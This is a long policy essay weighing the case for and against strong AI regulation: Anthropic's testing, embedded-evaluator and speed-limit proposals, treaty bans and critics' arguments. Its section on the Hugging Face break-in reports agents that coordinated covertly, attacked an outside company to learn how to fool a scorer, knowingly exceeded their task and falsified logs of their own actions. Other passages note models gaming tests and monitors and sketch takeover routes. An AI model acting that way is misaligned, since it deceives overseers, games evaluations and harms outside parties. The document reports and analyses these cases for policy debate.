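Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that governments have routine authority to block AI models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Outside evaluators would first examine the models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

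Amodei would base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration's approach. An aircraft maker has to show that a design meets safety standards before airlines can fly it, and the agency can ground a fleet already in service. He would let either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects test AI models. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, since an official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company.

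The comparison with aviation is imperfect because AI evaluators have much less to go on than aircraft inspectors, who have agreed tests and decades of crash investigations behind them. A model that can detect a test may also behave better in it than in use. Grounding works only for a model on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Still, under this approach evaluators would try to get past Halden's virus filters before 1 March, and if they succeeded, the agency could hold the model back until the filters improved.

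How often a government could block a model depends on the legal standard. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent, with about the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in the state laws. Halden's model would probably pass. Its filters nearly always work and nobody is known to be planning an attack, so the risk is hard to call imminent even if the possible harm is enormous. The draft would also let labs pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

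Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. This objection is serious because a law that names the only permitted grounds for blocking a release can rule out others. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

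The European Union can already block a model. Under its AI Act, a general model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Halden's maximum fine would be $60 million, sixty times California's maximum for one violation. But Halden would not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model in Europe.

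The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the EU's AI Act had postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as hiring or medical care, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters to people these systems are used to assess, but it did not suspend the Act's rules for frontier models.

### Speed limits and embedded evaluators

A law that covers only releases doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use, and the company can use that model to build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore wants the law to also cover training and internal use. The essay, published on 30 November, outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The rules would apply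 only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first two principles extend rules that Anthropic had already proposed for releases. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks these rules and the fifth principle together come close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a model because its capabilities had outgrown its safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent, which would remove the hurdle that made Anthropic's October draft so weak.

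Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who in the United States often work on site at the largest banks. An evaluator inside Halden could have learned of the model's escape when it happened and checked the company's account of it. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators and has begun working with them. A voluntary White House accord later that month encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

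One objection is that evaluators' access alone changes little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He was criticising Amodei's September proposal and Anthropic's voluntary monitoring, under which evaluators who find a problem have no such power behind them. The November principles would give evaluators a role in law, which answers Karpf's objection if Congress attaches serious penalties and requires evaluators to report their findings to someone who can act on them.

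The speed limit, the newest idea, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. The wait would give people time to look for flaws that the model might otherwise pass on to its successor. If Halden's model passed its tests, the company could sell it from 1 March but could not use it for capabilities research until early April at the soonest, and perhaps early May. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

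Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost laughably inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. The value of a longer wait also depends on what evaluators can learn in two or three months about a model that may recognise their tests.

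For the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, Amodei considered two methods in September: limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, and blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second, under a qualified agency, because it rewards companies for making models safer. But thresholds are harder to write into law. An inspector can count chips, but someone has to decide which test results make a model too capable for its safeguards, and companies will dispute the answer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve. He expects governments to attempt it anyway and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready.

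Amodei would still let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with it could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability matters for a company like Halden because a lawsuit after a disaster could cost far more than any fine in the state laws. But the lawsuit would come too late for the victims, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

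OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for action on 30 November, but less specifically. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with labs proving their safeguards before they pass each limit. This resembles Amodei's capability thresholds, but Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman propose no government role, waiting period or enforcement. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right. Before a regulator could hold Halden to either statement, it would have to decide what the limits were and who would enforce them.

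### Prohibition

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Supporters of prohibition want developers to stop until certain conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence sets such conditions, but it is a short petition with no compute threshold, inspector or penalty. A legislature that adopted it would have to decide when work on an ordinary model becomes work on superintelligence, and Halden's release might count as either.

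Under MIRI's draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. It would also restrict research that advances dangerous capabilities, because better methods could let someone build a dangerous model while staying under the limit. People could keep using today's safe applications. Halden's training run used 300 times the limit, so the company would have had no model to release.

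The treaty relies on verification because its members would not trust one another. They would track AI chips and check how the owners used them. Because the threshold is low, inspectors would have to watch installations far smaller than the industry's largest data centres. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, can perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly a month.

A treaty also binds governments rather than companies, so each member would need its own laws to punish a lab that ignored the limit. The AI Futures Project puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation in its long-term plan, but suggests that in reality it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A domestic limit could take effect without China's agreement, but it would not stop a Chinese company from training the same model.

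## Why do some people say strong rules are needed now?

The case for immediate, forceful regulation rests on five premises:

1. A permanent catastrophe is not a remote possibility.
2. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them.
3. The harm could be irreversible, so society could not learn from the first failure.
4. Companies in competition will not restrain themselves.
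5. Legislation takes years, so governments that wait for proof will act too late.

Someone who accepts all five premises has a reason to want binding rules before a disaster rather than after. The evidence for the premises is uneven. Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies are racing each other, but the claim about a permanent catastrophe depends on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. One event in the summer of 2026 bears on most of the premises.

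### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The models ran as agents, separate copies that each worked on a task without step-by-step supervision. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face.

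The agents were trying to pass the test. Some had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. They soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check their method, which it apparently did not do. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale.

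OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for a week. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The models had been running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses in its public products.

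Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. Their counts are therefore approximate, but the scale of the cooperation is not in doubt.

### How likely is a permanent catastrophe?

The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

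That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. To cause extinction, agents would need power over people as well as computers. They might get it by hiding inside the AI company's own systems, weakening the monitoring and influencing the training of their successors, while governments and armies came to depend on the company's models. Each step requires people to miss the earlier ones, which seemed less plausible before OpenAI failed to notice a break-in for a week.

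Some people with inside knowledge think the danger is high. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade is above 10% (Ali, 2026). He did not mean the models of the day, which he judged low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that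 it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026).

Hubinger was criticising his own employer, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. But his 10% is a judgement, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. People who fear AI are also more likely than others to take a job in alignment.

The evidence about how models behave is also less alarming than these estimates. In June, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. But METR knew of no agents, outside artificial scenarios, taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The break-in a month later fits this pattern fairly well, since the agents were trying to get a passing score.

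People who accept the premise reply that a system can become harmful without starting with a desire for power. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for something as trivial as a test result, and control over people and computers is useful for almost any goal. Their argument also doesn't depend on Hubinger's figure. Even a 1% chance would be too high to dismiss for an event that kills everyone, although how much delay it would justify would still have to be worked out. A critic who rejects the premise has to argue that the chance is much lower than 1%, and the break-in has made that harder.

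### Are capabilities outrunning control?

The best evidence that AI is accelerating is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff had deep access to the company. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the main finding. The capabilities of Anthropic's models grew about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and AI's contribution to the research is probably the main reason they are still growing at that rate. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

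Cotra explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Models improve through bigger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

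Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published part includes an index of model capabilities, so the finding that progress sped up is reasonably secure, but the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

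Faster progress supports the premise that capability is outpacing control only if control doesn't speed up too. AI can also help with safety research, and better models give researchers better material to study. METR judged in June that monitoring was likely to work on the most advanced models because they still reasoned in ordinary language, which people and other programs can read. But it found that real monitoring systems varied in quality and that agents could disable or fool them. There is no common scale for comparing capability with control, so the premise remains a judgement, although it was clearly true in OpenAI's case for a week in July.

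### Forecasts that differ by twenty years

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its predictions five days after METR published its assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term for AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

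They used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The methods are less independent than they look, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the forecast.

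The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. A 90th-percentile professional is less skilled than a top expert, so the disagreement may be even wider than the gap between the dates.

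The panel answered in April and May, before the summer acceleration that METR later measured, which is a good reason to discount the later dates. The AI Futures Project's record is also mixed. Its scenario "AI 2027" laid out how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. But in August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that the group now infers from METR's figures for November. The forecasters haven't settled on an explanation for that underestimate.

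Legislators can weigh both 2027 and 2047 without choosing between them. The earlier date may have only a modest chance of being right, but if it is, rules that take five years to write would come too late. If the later date is right, early rules would have imposed burdens needlessly, or at least far too soon.

### Could society learn from the first failure?

Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators then changed the rules. This method works only if people survive a failure and still have the power to make changes. Nobody could do that if the first serious AI failure killed everyone or put AI permanently in charge.

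No one can obtain direct evidence for this premise, but the break-in offers a hint. The agents researched ways to edit the record of their own actions. They meant to fool an automated scorer, but the same techniques altered transcripts that human investigators later read, and a hidden failure can grow for longer before anyone responds.

On the other hand, people learned from the break-in. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers all published reports within weeks. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and strengthened the isolation of models in testing. If fatal accidents are rare and small ones common, many small ones should come before a fatal one. Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That supports the hopeful view, because there have been warnings, but OpenAI's monitoring was still inadequate in July.

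Irreversible harm could also come slowly. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described a scenario called "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more economic, cultural and political work until institutions stop serving human interests. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but not the feedback that would stop it. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he expects serious social conflict well before a quiet surrender. His objection is convincing against a smooth decline but weak against a sudden takeover. It is also a poor reason to do without regulation, because demanding regulation is one way societies fight back.

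### Will competing companies hold back?

Axios describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer slowing down together to racing, but each company gains by going faster whatever its rivals do, so they race.

Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, endorses his warning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". He adds that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. It is hard to see how a company in that position could stay neutral about what pace of AI development is too fast.

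Companies also assess their own danger, sometimes badly. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger from automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk. The conclusion could still have been correct, but if one of the more cautious companies makes a weak case for its own safety, relying on all of them to restrain themselves looks unwise.

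In the November sequel to his essay, Amodei partially defends the companies by describing a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, but slowing down means giving up the lead that the companies are competing for. Amodei himself thinks the race to the bottom is real enough to need a law. He also warns that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without the government's support.

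The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July asked for that kind of help. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. Amodei signed, and OpenAI said as a company that the world might at some point need to pace AI. The letter is good evidence that employees doubt the companies can slow the race by themselves. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone could sign it while thinking a slowdown would never be necessary.

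### Is there time to wait for proof?

Some people say strong rules are needed now because AI is advancing faster than governments make laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the first of its postponed duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. In a June 2026 essay for Anthropic, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now produces most of the big AI companies' software. He thinks even the governments that have begun to act are at least a year behind.

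Governments can move much faster when they want to. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market without a new law. Those controls cover which foreigners may use a product, but they don't make anyone responsible for testing models or inspecting training runs. If officials wait for clear evidence before using their existing powers, as a critic could suggest, they can't respond to a danger that no one has reported.

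A better objection is that early laws are often bad, which is why Amodei at first favoured disclosure over detailed rules. A legislature can reduce this problem by creating an agency with clear powers and letting it revise the technical standards, but the legislature must still decide how much power to grant before it knows how much the agency will need.

"Proof" can also mean two things here. One is proof that a model can find unknown flaws in software, which came in the spring of 2026 and did little harm. The other is proof that AI can permanently disempower humanity, which would come when it happened. It is sensible to wait for the first kind but not the second, so much of the argument is about whether the first kind is a good enough guide to whether AI could disempower humanity.

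### Three arguments for acting now

People who agree that the time is short still disagree about why, and their demands differ as a result.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong rules must be in place before anyone builds superintelligence. They blame the method used to build it rather than any particular developer, so they think more evidence about particular models would change little and better evaluations would not solve the problem. They therefore demand a ban.

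Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes a similar demand with less certainty. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. His group estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the arrival of the superhuman researcher by only about two months.

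Amodei wants action because he thinks the evidence now supports it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He also warned in the essay that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive or act coherently in the world. Using them to study alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

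He therefore calls for a slower pace rather than a halt. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He followed this in November with principles for legislation. He could call for more as the evidence grows, and he says much stricter rules may become necessary if AI starts to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

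Amodei's case against the 2023 pause is weaker than his case for pacing now. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Legislators could have created an agency and trained inspectors, and governments could have begun to negotiate, though he is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned little. He now says that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that would have been true in 2023 as well.

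The third argument is that the political willingness to act may not last. In the spring, the Trump administration began acting as a gatekeeper in response to Claude Mythos, a model that found software flaws nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. The break-in and the resignations followed, and policymakers became more willing to act. But attention moves on, and Amodei recalls that the alarm of 2023 and 2024 produced a backlash. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that without groundwork, it will be too late to coordinate, or people will have to do so by much worse means.

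Someone persuaded by this argument would support whatever rules can pass soon and would build the tools to slow AI development before knowing whether they will be needed. But legislators in a hurry may pass a poor law and then consider the matter settled.

The three arguments lead to different positions on the FRONTIER Act, which has only weeks left in the current Congress. Someone worried that the political opening will close would vote for it now and try to strengthen it later. Someone who shares Amodei's reasoning would ask whether its powers match the dangers that models have already shown, and might want routine testing added first. A supporter of a ban could accept it only as a first step, because it lets companies keep training more capable models.

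### Which premises can a critic reject?

A critic can reject any one of the five premises and still support some regulation. A person who thinks extinction is a fantasy may want mandatory testing because of cyberattacks on hospitals, as Frazier does. If control is keeping up with capability, regular audits are a way to make sure it continues to. Someone who expects to learn from early failures should especially favor incident reporting, because other companies can't learn from an accident that is kept secret. Even a person who trusts the leading companies might want a legal minimum, to stop a careless newcomer from undercutting them. If legislatures can act quickly, they could write a law now whose strictest powers take effect only when a model crosses a stated danger threshold.

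A ban on training is much harder to defend without all five claims. If catastrophe is very unlikely, or if people could recover from it, the benefits a ban would postpone start to look too valuable to give up. If the ability to control AI is keeping pace with AI's capabilities, or if companies would stop by themselves, a ban is unnecessary. If governments could act in time once the danger was clear, they could wait until then to impose a ban.

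A person can also accept all five premises and still oppose a particular law, because the premises don't establish that the law would work, that its drawbacks would be tolerable, or that the people imposing it have the right to do so.

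## Why do others say strong rules would do more harm?

Opponents of strong rules make five main arguments: delay leads to lost lives and slower growth, slowing down in the United States would let China take the lead, early rules target the wrong things, regulation protects the largest companies, and a government strong enough to stop AI research is itself a danger. Some opponents also think the fear of AI is mostly baseless. David Sacks told CBS News in September 2026, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

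Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can still accept some of these arguments. The argument about delay depends most on the danger being small. The arguments about large companies and state power hold up even if the danger is great, and the other two depend on the kind of danger.

### Does delay cost lives?

Andreessen argues that AI will save people whom nothing else would save in time, and that rules would delay it. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If AI research would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. Those deaths would also be easy to overlook, because the victims couldn't complain to a legislator, as people injured by a technology can.

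In his September essay, Amodei agrees that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wants to slow down anyway, and expects that progress "will still seem fast".

The second premise is weaker. A new drug spends years in clinical trials, so making a company wait 90 days before it uses a model to build the next model need not delay any cure by 90 days. Rules for frontier models also leave researchers free to use existing models and specialised systems. An accelerationist can reply that the most general models are becoming the best scientific tools, so holding them back slows every field at once. This is a good argument against a ban lasting decades, but not against requiring an audit.

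The evidence that strong rules slow growth is thin. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) says the EU's AI Act has stifled European AI. His example is Meta's decision not to release a multimodal Llama model in Europe. But Meta made that decision in July 2024, before the Act was in force, and complained mainly about data protection law. The example shows that regulation can keep a product out of a market, but not that the AI Act did.

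Andreessen can leave out the deaths AI might cause because he treats it as a tool that people will always control. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has to count those deaths as well as the lives it would save.

### What happened to nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the usual historical example of over-regulation. People who cite it say that it is much safer than competing fuels and that safety rules made it too expensive to build.

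The evidence for the first claim is good. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that coal causes about 25, mostly from air pollution. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at those rates a coal plant built in its place would kill about 200 people a year. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

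Researchers disagree about the second claim. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and they fell in South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that the comparison used "overnight" costs, which leave out the interest a builder pays during construction. That interest is a large part of the price of a slow project.

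Even if the comparison is sound, it doesn't show that regulation alone made American reactors more expensive. South Korea also regulates reactors, but it built similar designs one after another. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the supervision was a response to regulators, so nobody can cleanly separate soft costs from the cost of regulation. Utilities had also begun to cancel reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast.

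Regulation probably did make American nuclear power more expensive, and people probably died from the resulting coal smoke. That is a reason not to assume that strict rules are safe. However, the nuclear example can't show how strictly to regulate a technology whose worst accident might kill everyone, since even Chernobyl came nowhere near that.

Accelerationists also have reason to worry about accidents. Radiation from Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, yet the accident turned much of the public against the nuclear industry. An AI company that wants to move fast over the next twenty years therefore has its own reasons to want rules that prevent an early accident.

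### Would a slower United States lose to China?

Plenty of people who are not accelerationists worry about China taking the lead in AI. Sexton calls regulating AI in order to slow it "a fool's errand", because the technology would advance anyway and take a worse course under Chinese leadership. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, says accelerationists have noticed that "delay is murder" loses votes and now talk about China instead. He used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI regulation.

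The argument depends on how close China is to the United States in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights. The Internet Governance Project lists three such releases from the summer of 2026: Zhipu's GLM 5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight models were still some months behind the best American models.

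A lead of about seven months leaves room for some rules. The two-month delay that the AI Futures Project expects from Amodei's waiting period would use up less than a third of the lead, while a unilateral pause of several years would use up all of it. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a ban in one country than against testing, audits or short waits. American companies' lead may also be larger in unreleased models, but outsiders can't measure it.

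China can gain ground through sales as well as capability. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 was cheap, and businesses adopted it. In July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter, which more than 100 companies signed, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. If American rules made it hard to release such models, businesses that want to run a model on their own computers would have more reason to choose a Chinese one.

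Hyams replies that the race itself is the problem. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. He also says that much of their progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they advance by copying American models, they would probably slow down when American companies did. He points out that the administration warning about China has also reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to the country.

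The point about chips is hard to answer. The point about distillation helps him less than he thinks, because a company that copies the leader catches up when the leader stops. It might then continue alone, more slowly. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, so the 5% understates what China can use.

Hyams adds that China already has some of the world's tightest AI controls, including rules on deepfakes and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI. These controls show that the Chinese government is willing to restrain its companies, but not that it would limit the capabilities of its best models, which a slowdown would require.

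Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, discussed AI during a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US could use the channel to tell China that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country trains, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said that it must develop under human control. The summit suggests that China is more willing to talk about AI than the race argument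 usually assumes, but it doesn't show that China is willing to slow down.

The Internet Governance Project finds it incoherent to seek China's cooperation while denying it advanced chips. This seems too harsh, since the United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting what the Soviets could buy. Amodei wants both cooperation and chip restrictions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he reasons that there are other ways to hold China back and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

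If the main danger is that a hostile government will use AI for conquest or cyberattacks, the case for staying ahead gets stronger as the technology gets more dangerous. But it makes little difference which country builds a superintelligence first if the main danger is that nobody can control it.

### Do early rules hit the wrong targets?

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, says that people who want a comprehensive AI law make the basic mistake of assuming there is "one" AI. He sees AI as separate tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, which all have their own laws and regulators already. He would rely mainly on those laws and modify them as needed. He is also sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, since most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that can do the public little harm.

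The EU's AI Act is good evidence that early rules can fail to cover later AI systems. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single intended use, so legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models while they were negotiating the bill. If the law had passed two years sooner, it would have covered hiring software but not the models that most of the current argument is about.

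But this example also counts against Lind. The EU's first draft took the approach he recommends, regulating uses and not models, and failed for that reason. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before anyone had used the models in medicine, commerce or any other field, so a regulator for one of those fields would have had no reason to be watching.

Lind claims support from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan did say that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. But she also said that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

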